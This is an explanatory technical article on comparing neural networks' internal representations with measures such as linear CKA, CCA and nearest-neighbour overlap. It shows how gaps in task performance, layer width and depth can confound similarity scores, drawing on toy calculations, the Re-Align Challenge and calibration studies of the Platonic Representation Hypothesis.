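# Comparing the internal representations of models that differ in task performance

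## What does a representational similarity score measure, and why are unequal models a problem?

An artificial neural network passes an input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron. To compare the internal representations of two networks, a researcher gives both the same inputs, records the activations at one layer of each, and computes a score for how similar the two sets of activations are. Neuroscientists used this approach to compare brain areas, individuals and species before machine-learning researchers adopted it widely in the 2010s. It is now common in work on image classifiers and language models.

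A layer's *representation* is a matrix of its recorded activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. A *representational similarity* score reduces two such matrices, computed on the same inputs, to a single number. That number is hard to interpret when the networks differ in *competence*, which is how well each performs the task under study, as measured by accuracy, loss or success rate. In this *asymmetric-competence problem*, if one network solves the task and the other mostly fails, a low score could reflect a difference in kind between them or only that one of them has not learned the task.

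### Why researchers compare representations

In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues asked whether networks with nearly equal accuracy had learned the same features or different ones that worked equally well. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. They then paired each neuron in one network with its most correlated neuron in another. Some pairs had correlations close to 1, but for other neurons the best match correlated at only about 0.3, so some features belonged to a single training run.

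Later work extends this question to different architectures. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) compared convolutional networks with transformers, two families of architecture used for images, and concluded that family is the main predictor of representational similarity. But their models also differed in training data and training objective, and some of the convolutional networks had random, untrained weights, so factors other than architecture could have produced the clusters they found.

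Interpretability researchers also have a practical reason to compare representations. They usually study how one model at a time computes its outputs, and they want to know whether their findings apply to other models. Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, compared 11 language models of about 7 billion parameters each and found substantial differences between some of them. They concluded that representations do not seem to be universal, which may limit how far findings from any single model generalise.

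### Linear CKA

The most common score in this literature is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Statisticians and kernel-method researchers had used it before, but Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues first used it to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) counts it among the most widely used measures.

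Take two representations *X* and *Y* of the same *n* inputs, and subtract from each column its mean. Neurons in one network have no natural counterpart in the other, and the two layers may have different widths, so comparing the columns directly makes little sense. CKA compares inputs with inputs instead. For each network, form the Gram matrix, an *n*-by-*n* table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the inner product of the activations for inputs *i* and *j*. Both tables now have the same size. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

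$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^\top,\,YY^\top\rangle_F}{\|XX^\top\|_F\,\|YY^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

To compute the score, we multiply the two tables entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the overall size of each table. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is high when both networks treat the same pairs of inputs as alike.

A toy case makes this concrete. Suppose each layer has only one neuron and the inputs are two photographs of cats followed by two of dogs. The first network responds with 1, 1, −1, −1, so it separates cats from dogs. The second responds with 1, −1, 1, −1, because it has picked up whether the photograph was taken indoors. Their CKA is 0. Had the second network responded with 3, 1, −1, −3, separating the animals less tidily, the CKA would be 0.8. (With one neuron each, CKA is just the squared correlation.)

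With many neurons, some patterns of response count for more than others. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA can also be written as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

where each *u* is a principal pattern of variation across the inputs and its *λ* is the amount of variance along that pattern. A few high-variance patterns can therefore settle the score. In the layer before the output of two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks shared a subspace of roughly ten dimensions, one for each class. The weighting has a cost. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, point to earlier work by Ding and colleagues, who deleted low-variance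 components from a representation. CKA failed to register the deletion even where it significantly lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on what remained.

### Other measures, and what leaves them unchanged

Two matrices can differ in their entries and still hold the same information. For example, the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so shuffling the columns should not change a similarity score. A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if the transformation does not change the score, and choosing a measure's invariances means deciding which differences count.

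Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Like CKA, it starts with a table of similarities between inputs for each model, but the researcher chooses how to calculate the similarities and how to compare the two tables. The original version uses Pearson correlation to fill each table and Spearman rank correlation to compare them.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer and a weighted sum of the neurons in the other that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with those already found, and averages the correlations. A variant, SVCCA, first discards the low-variance components as noise.

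Procrustes distance is the gap that remains between two representations after rotating or reflecting one of them to fit the other as closely as possible. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and there is no fixed upper limit.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. An input's nearest neighbours in a network are the inputs whose activations are most similar to its own. The score reflects only local structure. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for CKNNA, a hybrid that computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks.

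Model stitching tests whether two networks' representations are compatible by joining parts of the networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) connected the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small linear layer. If the combined network performs about as well as the second network did, the second network can use the first one's representation. They found that image classifiers with the same architecture, trained from different starting weights, could usually be joined this way with little loss in performance.

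The table shows which changes to one representation leave each score unchanged. All rows but the last follow the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023). The last row is based on which changes an affine connecting layer (a linear map plus a shift) can undo.

| Measure | Reordering neurons | Rotation or reflection | Rescaling everything | Any invertible linear map | Shifting all items equally |
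|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | no change | no change | no change | changes | no change |
| RSA (correlation-based) | no change | depends on the similarity function | no change | changes | depends on the similarity function |
| CCA | no change | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Procrustes distance | no change | no change | changes, unless normalised first | changes | changes, unless centered first |
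| Nearest-neighbour overlap (cosine) | no change | no change | no change | changes | changes |
| Stitching, affine layer | no change in principle | no change in principle | no change in principle | no change in principle | no change in principle |

A similarity measure can be invariant to too many transformations. A network's next layer could undo any invertible linear map, which seems a reason to ignore such maps when comparing representations. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure invariant to all of them gives every pair the same score if the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because some linear map will generally turn one such representation into any other of the same kind. They also tested measures on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, trained from different starting weights. A good measure should match each layer to the same layer in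 another copy. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the variants of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformers, every measure did reasonably well and the differences mostly disappeared. The networks being compared shared an architecture and a training recipe, so these results give little evidence of how CKA behaves when one network is much worse than the other.

Measures with the same invariances can still disagree. In their study of 7-billion-parameter models, Klabunde and colleagues applied four such measures to the same pairs of models. The measures ranked the pairs quite differently on a commonsense-reasoning benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. They agreed better on a coding benchmark, where the average was 0.65.

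### Representational and functional similarity

Every method in the table except stitching compares activations. *Functional similarity* concerns outputs, that is, whether two models give the same answers and whether they make mistakes on the same items. It has separate metrics, such as error consistency, which measures whether two models share more mistakes than expected from their accuracies alone.

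The survey by Klabunde and colleagues explains that two models can give the same outputs from quite different representations. But if their outputs differ substantially, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. A large gap in performance means a large difference in outputs, so the models' representations are likely to differ somewhere too.

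### A low score between a strong model and a weak one

Suppose a team trains architectures A and B on the same classification task. A reaches 95% accuracy and B reaches 40%. The team computes linear CKA between a late layer of each and gets a low value, say 0.2. At least four explanations fit this score, so it does not by itself show that the two architectures represent the task differently.

A low similarity score between models A and B may mean that both have learned something about the task but encode it differently. Most studies of architecture aim to find this kind of difference. Li and colleagues found network-specific features among equally accurate networks, which shows that representations can differ without any gap in competence.

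B may instead have failed to learn the task. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks resemble one another far more than they resemble untrained ones. If the leading patterns in A's late layers separate the classes, and B never learned to separate them, B has no corresponding patterns to compare. The low score would then have little to do with how B's architecture represents the task when training succeeds.

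The low score might also come from variation between B's training runs. A *seed* is the random number that fixes a run's starting weights and the order of its training data. If two runs of B that differ only in their seeds have a CKA of 0.2 with each other, the team can learn almost nothing about the difference between the architectures from a CKA of 0.2 between A and B.

Finally, the estimator may be giving a misleading score, and since 2019 researchers have documented several ways this can happen with CKA. Davari and colleagues proved that moving a subset of the inputs, even just one, far enough in activation space lowers linear CKA even when everything else stays in place. For a typical point, their formula gives a limiting score near √*d*/*n*, where *d* is the effective number of dimensions and *n* the number of inputs. With 100 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, the score is about 0.001.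 In a trained image classifier, they shifted a whole class in a direction that left the boundaries between classes intact. CKA fell to nearly 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues got a milder result by stitching a network to itself and training the connecting layer to lower CKA. The score fell below 0.7, but accuracy barely changed.

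These are deliberate manipulations, and Davari and colleagues say such cases may never arise in many applications. But they cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a few dominant inputs, present without any tampering, produced high CKA between the later layers of large networks. Noise is a more common problem. A derivation in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong task-irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations lowers CKA to the order of √(*k*/*P*) at most, where *k* is the number of dimensions in the representation and *P* is the number of inputs. With ten dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1. A weak model whose activations vary mostly with things irrelevant to the task could therefore score low even if the relevant part matched A's perfectly.

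The error can also make scores too high. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that CKA depends on the ratio of neurons to inputs and can score unrelated representations above zero by chance. More data helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA stabilised at 10,000 images, while one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. But Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, showed that CKA has no unbiased estimator, meaning that no formula applied to a limited sample gives the right value on average in every case. They propose a related distance that has one, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/*M* + 1/*N* for *M* inputs and *N* sampled neurons. Even a precise score holds only for the inputs used.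 *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this point formally, and adds that rescaling or duplicating some of a network's features changes how much weight CKA gives them.

The four explanations can be true together. B might have learned part of the task, in its own way, less reliably from run to run, and with noisier activations, and a score of 0.2 could come from any mixture of these. With A at 95% and B at 40%, A must be right and B wrong on at least 55 of every 100 items, so their outputs differ a great deal. But a weak model does not always get a low CKA. When Sirikova and Chan deleted the smallest weights from trained image models, CKA between each pruned model and its original often stayed above 0.8 even with 40% of the weights gone, while accuracy often fell much more steeply. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with an untrained one and with one that had memorised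 random labels. They found fairly high CKA in the early layers in both cases, although the learned filters looked nothing alike. The team therefore cannot tell from the accuracies alone whether the 55-point gap produced the low score.

Statisticians call this problem confounding. A *confound* is a third factor that varies with the factor under study and also affects the outcome, making it impossible to tell which of the two is responsible. Here the factor under study is architecture, the outcome is the similarity score, and the confound is task performance. The term fits loosely at this stage, because B's architecture may be the reason B performs badly. In that case, the performance gap is one of the ways architecture affects the score.

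## How does a performance gap change the score?

A network that fails a task lacks some or all of the activation patterns that a competent one has, such as those that separate cats from dogs. The effect on linear CKA depends on how large the missing patterns are relative to the rest of the competent network's representation. The score can fall steeply, barely change, or in some cases rise.

### From Gram matrices to pattern strengths

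Any centered Gram matrix splits into a sum of simpler tables:

$$K=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_i u_i^\top$$

Each *u* is a pattern over the inputs, a list of *n* numbers, one per input, scaled to length 1. In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs, the responses 1, 1, −1, −1 form such a pattern before scaling. The patterns within one model are orthogonal, so they don't correlate with each other. A pattern's *strength* is *λ*, the variance along it.

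Kornblith and colleagues used this decomposition to derive their weighted formula for CKA. The formula becomes much simpler if both models draw on one common stock of patterns. Let *a* be the strength of a pattern in model A and *b* its strength in model B, with zero for a pattern the model lacks. All products of two different patterns vanish, which leaves

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

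This is the cosine similarity of the two lists of strengths. A pattern adds to the numerator only if both models have it, but to the denominator if either one does, so any pattern that only one model has lowers the score. Patterns in real models overlap partially, and the full formula weights each pair of patterns by its squared overlap.

### A toy case with no difference in architecture

As a hypothetical example, suppose every model has an input pattern of strength 1, which comes from the images (their overall brightness, say) and is the same in all models. Every model also has a private pattern of strength 1, which arises by chance in its training run and is not shared with any other model. Only competent models have a third pattern, the task pattern, with strength 2.

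| Pair | Calculation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Two competent models | (1·1 + 2·2) / (√6 · √6) | 0.83 |
| Two failing models | (1·1) / (√2 · √2) | 0.50 |
| One competent, one failing | (1·1 + 2·0) / (√6 · √2) | 0.29 |

Nothing in this set-up refers to architecture, but suppose all the competent models happen to come from architecture A and all the failing ones from architecture B. Pairs of A runs then score 0.83, pairs of B runs score 0.50, and pairs across the two architectures score 0.29. A researcher would expect this result if A and B represented the task differently, but here it comes entirely from one missing pattern.

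If the two models are otherwise alike in their strengths, the mixed pair's score is the failing pair's score multiplied by √(1 − *q*), where *q* is the task pattern's share of the sum of the squared strengths in the competent model. In the toy case *q* is 4/6, so the mixed pair's score is 0.58 × 0.50 = 0.29.

### When the gap hardly shows, or raises the score

The score can stay high when the input pattern dominates. If a competent model has strength 3 on the input pattern and 1 on the task pattern, a failing model has 3 and 0, and neither has a private pattern, their CKA is 9/(√10 · 3), or 0.95. Most researchers would read that as near-identity, even though the failing model doesn't represent the task pattern at all. The task pattern holds a quarter of the competent model's variance, but *q* is only a tenth because it depends on squared strengths.

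Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived this dependence for a slightly different change. They replaced one component of a dataset with random noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original. CKA falls by roughly the component's share of the squared variances. Normalized Bures similarity, a related measure, falls by the component's share of the unsquared variances. If the failing model in the example above had noise of strength 1 in place of the task pattern, CKA would be 0.90 and normalized Bures similarity would be 0.75. How much a performance gap changes the score therefore depends partly on the measure.

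Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to raise its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. As the similarity rose, they tested whether a linear classifier could read the task variables from the synthetic data. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. CKA came close to its maximum of 1 while the classifier still identified the relevant feature less accurately from the synthetic data than from the real recordings. In a second dataset, the similarity score at which the synthetic data held 90% of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. These results show that CKA can be high even when task information is missing, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks, because the synthetic data came from optimised noise.

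Task patterns may also be weak in trained networks. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned both an easy and a hard feature of their inputs, but the easy feature explained more of the variance in their representations. Training the hard feature to convergence first narrowed the difference somewhat, but the easy feature still dominated. A classifier could also decode the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. If a task depends on the hard feature, a model that succeeds and one that fails may therefore both represent the easy feature strongly and differ only in a component to which CKA gives little weight.

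A performance gap can also make two architectures look more alike than they would if both had succeeded. Suppose A and B solve the task in unrelated ways. Each has the shared input pattern at strength 1 and its own task pattern at strength 2. When both succeed, their similarity score is 1/5, or 0.20. If B fails and has only the input pattern, the score rises to 1/√5, or 0.45, because B lacks the task pattern that differed from A's.

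A performance gap can therefore bias the score in either direction. Compared with the score for two successful models, the gap lowered CKA from 0.83 to 0.29 in the first example and from 1 to 0.95 in the second, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.45 in the third. No fixed correction would work for all three examples, and a researcher cannot tell from the accuracies alone which case applies.

### Class structure in real image models

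In an image classifier, the task patterns are mostly differences between classes. The 2026 Re-Align Challenge, organised by a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gave some idea of how much these differences contribute to CKA. Entrants worked with a fixed pool of 141 vision models. In the Blue Team track, they looked for the 20 models with the most similar representations, and in the Red Team track, for 1,000 images on which the models' representations differed most. The images had to come from ObjectNet or from the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The organisers scored both tracks by CKA, averaged over all pairs of models. They received seven submissions and accepted five reports.

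One might try to make models disagree by showing them strange or very varied images. The winning Red Team entrants argued for the opposite in their report, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*. They split a model's activations into two parts, *X* = *M* + *W*. The row of *M* for each image is the mean activation of its class, and the row of *W* is the image's deviation from that mean. With *H* as the matrix that subtracts column means, the centered Gram matrix becomes

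$$K_c=H\,(MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top)\,H$$

If the images span several well-separated classes, the term in *MM*ᵀ dominates. If they all belong to one class, the rows of *M* are identical, so centering reduces *M* to zero and leaves only *HWW*ᵀ*H*, which contains the differences between images of that class.

The squaring of strengths explains why the class means can dominate so heavily. Suppose ten classes give nine patterns that separate them, and these hold half of a model's variance. The other half is spread evenly over 450 patterns within classes. Each class pattern is then 50 times as strong as each of the others, and together the nine have 98% of the total squared strength. This fits the roughly ten shared dimensions that Kornblith and colleagues found in their ten-class networks, in a layer of 64 neurons. It also means that a failing model with no class patterns at all could score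 at most 0.14 against this competent one, even if the two agreed perfectly on everything within classes. (A real failing model will usually have some class structure, if only because images of the same class tend to look alike.)

The entrants restricted their search to 6,250 images of dogs and their wild relatives. They ran these through 25 models and used an optimiser to pick the 1,000 images on which the models agreed least. The Red Team score was 1 minus the mean CKA. Their entry scored 0.554, so its mean CKA was about 0.45. The lowest-ranked entry they list, in 72nd place, scored 0.393, a mean CKA of about 0.61.

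The result agrees with the derivation but does not isolate the derived effect. Restricting the images to dogs shrinks the differences between class means but does not remove them. The candidates included 118 breeds and 7 wild species, each a separate ImageNet class, and a model trained on ImageNet has learned to tell them apart. *Dogs aren't Cars*, the entrants' abstract on both tracks, therefore overstates the effect when it describes the restriction as removing the categorical signal entirely. The optimiser also contributed to the drop, but its share is unknown because the report has no score for 1,000 dog images picked at random. The runner-up's score was almost the same, at 0.550.

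In the Blue Team report *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, the entrants estimated CKA on two sets of 500 images before submitting their choice of models. One set came from Imagenette, which has ten easily separated classes, and the other from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. A mixed group of 20 convolutional networks and transformers had a mean CKA of 0.96 on Imagenette and 0.75 on CIFAR-100. On the organisers' own images, it scored 0.68. The entrants concluded that such models agree about coarse categories and diverge when they must make finer distinctions. CIFAR-100 images also have much lower resolution, so the number of classes was not the only difference between the sets. Still, the same models went from near-identical to clearly different representations when only the images changed.

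### Does CKA measure shared competence?

The team that won the Red Team track also won the Blue Team track. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* describes how the team ran an optimiser over the whole pool of models, with no restriction on architecture. The optimiser selected mostly small convolutional networks, many of them designed for mobile devices. This set had a mean CKA of 0.759 on the organisers' images, against 0.556 for the challenge's baseline. The result surprised the team, which had read Sirikova and Chan's finding that models cluster by architecture family and predicted that vision transformers would form the tightest group.

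*Dogs aren't Cars* proposes that small networks have too little capacity to develop representations of their own, so they converge on the class structure that any competent classifier needs. It calls this "capacity-forced convergence". In the toy case, small networks would have weak private patterns. Halving the private strength from 1 to 0.5 raises the score of two competent models from 0.83 to 0.95, with the task pattern unchanged. The paper concludes from the two tracks together that, on images from many categories, CKA measures shared task competence more than shared representation.

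That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because every model in the pool was competent. The team makes this point when explaining why the models agree on coarse categories. Competence did vary a little. One of the 20 winners belongs to the LCNet family, and PaddleClas' *ImageNet Model zoo overview* lists a version of the same size with a reference accuracy of 63.1% on ImageNet. Another is VGG-11, which reached 68.75% in a training run by MMPretrain. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so neither is close to failing. The challenge can show that class structure strongly affects CKA among models that have it, but we can only infer from the formula what happens when one model lacks it.

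The low-capacity explanation also has problems. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for vgg11.tv_in1k*, VGG-11 has 132.9 million parameters, about 70 times as many as the LCNet model. Parameter count is a crude measure of capacity, but a network that large does not fit this explanation well. The rival Blue Team report attributes the 0.729 score of its own best set to similar architectures and training recipes instead. Four models appear in both sets, so the two explanations partly concern the same networks. Nobody in the challenge varied capacity while holding architecture and training fixed, which would be necessary to test the two explanations separately.

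The contrast with transformers was also smaller than the winners believed. Their transformer-only set had a mean CKA of 0.49 on one set of trial images and 0.39 on the other, and they never submitted it. The rival team submitted a set of only vision transformers, which scored 0.70 on the official images, within about 0.06 of the winning set.

If CKA mainly measured shared competence, competent models should rarely score low against each other on varied images. Another Red Team report, *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection*, gives a mean CKA of 0.087 for 20 models from the pool on 2,048 ImageNet images. The entrants had picked these models to be as dissimilar as possible, so the figure is an extreme. They also resized and normalised the images identically for every model, although the pool includes networks built for inputs from 160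 to 1,024 pixels. Unsuitable inputs may therefore explain some of the low scores. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that competence alone produces a high score.

In a broader test, the relationship between accuracy gaps and similarity depended on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compares CKA with the absolute difference in accuracy for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. On most datasets with a single domain, such as flowers or pets, pairs with larger accuracy gaps had clearly lower CKA, and no pairs combined strong performance with dissimilar representations. The relationship was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs performed well despite low CKA. The researchers suggest that ImageNet's varied classes and backgrounds let networks succeed using many different features, while flower and pet datasets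 offer fewer features to rely on.

This is nearly the opposite of what the winning team's account predicts. If coarse categories carry the signal of competence, the link should be strongest on images from many categories, and ImageNet is the clearest example. A narrow range of accuracies could explain part of the discrepancy, since some of the 64 models had trained on ImageNet and few are likely to do badly on it. Correlating CKA with the gap alone also mixes two quite different kinds of pair. In the toy case, a pair with no gap scores 0.83 if both models succeed and 0.50 if both fail.

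Two models can be equally accurate without having the same class structure. A network must separate the classes to classify accurately, but the strength of each separation can differ from one network to another. Two models could both reach 95% accuracy with very different strengths on the same patterns, or with patterns that only partly overlap, and the CKA score would reflect the difference. The evidence supports the claim that, on images from many classes, CKA mostly measures whether two models arrange the classes alike. This is narrower than the winning team's claim. A model that has not learned to separate the classes will usually score low, but some models that have learned to separate them will also score low.

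## Are better models more alike, or only larger?

If learning a task well leads networks to the same representation, models that perform well should resemble each other more than they resemble models that fail, whatever their architectures. Several experiments suggest that they do. But better models are often also larger, and size can raise a similarity score even when two models have nothing in common.

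### Networks that generalise and networks that memorise

Some of the earliest evidence comes from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained two groups of five networks with the same architecture. One group learned the true labels. The networks in the other group all learned the same shuffled labels, which they could only memorise because the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Both groups reached near-zero training loss, but only the first could classify new images.

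The researchers compared layers with projection-weighted CCA. Plain CCA counts every pair of matched directions equally, including many that are only noise. The projection-weighted version gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Subtracting the weighted average correlation from 1 gives a distance.

In the early layers, the networks were about equally far apart whichever labels they had learned. In the later layers, the generalising networks were much closer to one another than the memorising networks were. Success on the training set was therefore not enough to make networks alike, since the five memorising networks had all learned the same labels but were as far from each other as from the generalising networks.

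Size cannot explain this result, because every network had the same architecture. But the two groups learned different labels, so the experiment compares two kinds of learning rather than two levels of competence at one task. A network that had learned the true labels badly might not behave like either group.

Morcos and colleagues then varied the width of the layers from a quarter of the default to seven times the default, training five networks at each width. Wider networks learned more similar representations and were more accurate on new images. The correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance was −0.96. The researchers computed the distance from training images alone and suggested that it might predict test accuracy without a separate validation set.

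But width changed along with accuracy, and width alone could make networks more alike. In the limit of infinite width, each neuron acts like a random draw from one common distribution of functions. Two layers with enough draws cover the same functions, so the CCA distance between them goes to zero. Morcos and colleagues mention this theory. To keep layer size from distorting the measurement, they compared only 128 randomly chosen neurons from the final layer of each network, which is the whole layer in the narrowest networks. The wider networks were therefore probably more alike, but we can't tell from the experiment whether width or accuracy was the cause.

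In a third experiment, the researchers held size fixed, training 200 networks with the same architecture but different learning rates and starting weights. The networks fell into five clusters that corresponded to learning rate, even though all had similar training loss and many had similar test accuracy. Networks of the same size and roughly equal performance can therefore still differ systematically.

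Stitching is another way to test whether successful networks are alike, and *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) uses it for this purpose. Csiszárik and colleagues found that trained networks of one architecture can usually be joined with little loss, which fits the view that successful networks are alike. When the networks differ in performance, the order of joining matters, whereas CKA gives the same number in either order. A strong network's lower layers may supply everything a weak network's upper layers need, while the reverse combination fails.

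### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations of different networks are converging, even when one network processes pictures and another processes text. They hypothesize that all of these networks are approaching one statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

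To compare a vision model with a language model, a researcher gives the vision model pictures and the language model their captions, so each row of the first matrix comes from a picture and the same row of the second comes from its caption. The benchmark of Huh and colleagues has 1,024 picture-caption pairs. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Their main score was nearest-neighbour overlap with *k* = 10. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), one of several re-analyses, applies this design to 12 language models from three families and 17 vision transformers, for a total of 204 model pairs.

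Huh and colleagues plotted the scores against how well each language model predicts web text, and found that better language models matched the vision models more closely on which items are close together. This result depended on the measure, however. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) quotes Huh and colleagues as finding only "a very weak trend" with CKA, even among models that all handled pictures or all handled text.

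Better language models tend to have more and wider layers. Greater width and greater depth can each raise a similarity score by chance.

### How width and depth raise scores by chance

The *chance floor* is the score that two unrelated representations receive. We can calculate it for linear CKA in a simple case. Let *X* and *Y* be *n* × *d* matrices whose entries are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The matrices are unrelated, so we might expect a CKA of 0.

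The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared entries of *X*ᵀ*Y*. Each of the *d*² entries is a sum of *n* random products, so each entry has mean 0 and variance *n*. The squares can't cancel because none are negative, and their expected sum is *nd*².

The denominator depends on *X*ᵀ*X* and *Y*ᵀ*Y*. In *X*ᵀ*X*, the *d* entries on the diagonal have an expected square of *n*² + 2*n*, and the other *d*(*d* − 1) entries have an expected square of *n*. The expected sum of squares is

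$$d(n^2+2n)+d(d-1)n=nd(n+d+1)$$

The same holds for *Y*ᵀ*Y*, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)}=\frac{d}{n+d+1}$$

This is an approximation because it divides one average by another. It also leaves out centering, which would only change the denominator from *n* + *d* + 1 to *n* + *d*.

| Neurons per layer | Chance floor, 1,024 inputs | Chance floor, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
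| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

The team in the first section measured a CKA of 0.2 between a strong model and a weak one. Two unrelated layers of 256 neurons could produce that score on 1,024 inputs.

Real layers usually have a lower floor than the table suggests, because some directions carry much more variance than others. If both layers have the same set of variances *λ*, the calculation still works when *d* is the effective number of dimensions, (Σ*λ*)²/Σ*λ*². A layer with 4,096 neurons but only 50 effective dimensions has a floor of about 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. A failing model can therefore have a higher floor than a successful model of the same width, because training may concentrate the successful model's variance in a few class patterns while the failing model's variance stays spread over many directions.

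Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the same dependence on width, which is *d*/*n* to a first approximation. They also prove that the inflation persists when two models share something. In their example, the true CKA is below 1, but the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen and the number of inputs stays fixed. With enough independent dimensions, the activations for any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, so both Gram matrices have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, and they look the same.

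Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two models are unrelated, each item's *k* neighbours in one model are a random choice from the other *n* − 1 items, so the expected overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1). With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01, regardless of the models' width.

Depth matters because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 possible pairs, while two with 128 layers each have 16,384. The highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models and found that the best CKA rose with the number of layers. Deeper models are often wider too, so this effect adds to that of width.

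### What remains after calibration

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance floor from the models' own activations. They shuffle the rows of one matrix, which pairs the activations for one picture with those for another picture's caption, then recompute the score. They do this 200 to 500 times. Shuffling preserves the widths, variances and number of items, and destroys only the correspondence between items.

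They then put the real score and all the shuffled scores in order and take a high-ranking value as the threshold *τ*. With 200 shuffles and a 5% error rate, it is the 191st smallest of the 201 scores. For a measure whose maximum is 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. Calibration can reverse a ranking. For example, a pair of wide models that scores 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 has a calibrated score of 0.25, while a pair of narrower models that scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.20 gets 0.50.

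When the reported score is the best of many layer pairs, the whole search has to be repeated for each shuffle. The researchers apply one shuffle to every layer of a model, compare all the layer pairs again, and keep the highest score. They set the threshold from these highest scores. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the best would still leave some inflation.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to the 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlates with the language model's performance rank.

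| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (*k* = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKNNA (*k* = 10) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

(The figures for Procrustes cover only 48 of the pairs, because it takes longer to compute.)

The trend weakened considerably for every measure of overall geometry but hardly changed for the measures based on close neighbours. The bias correction for CKA adjusts for width but not for choosing the best layers, which may be why the trend for bias-corrected CKA was still 0.65 before calibration.

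The researchers say the trend in calibrated CKA disappeared. That is a little strong for linear CKA, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the vision and language models shared some overall structure. Calibration mainly removed the evidence that better language models share more of it.

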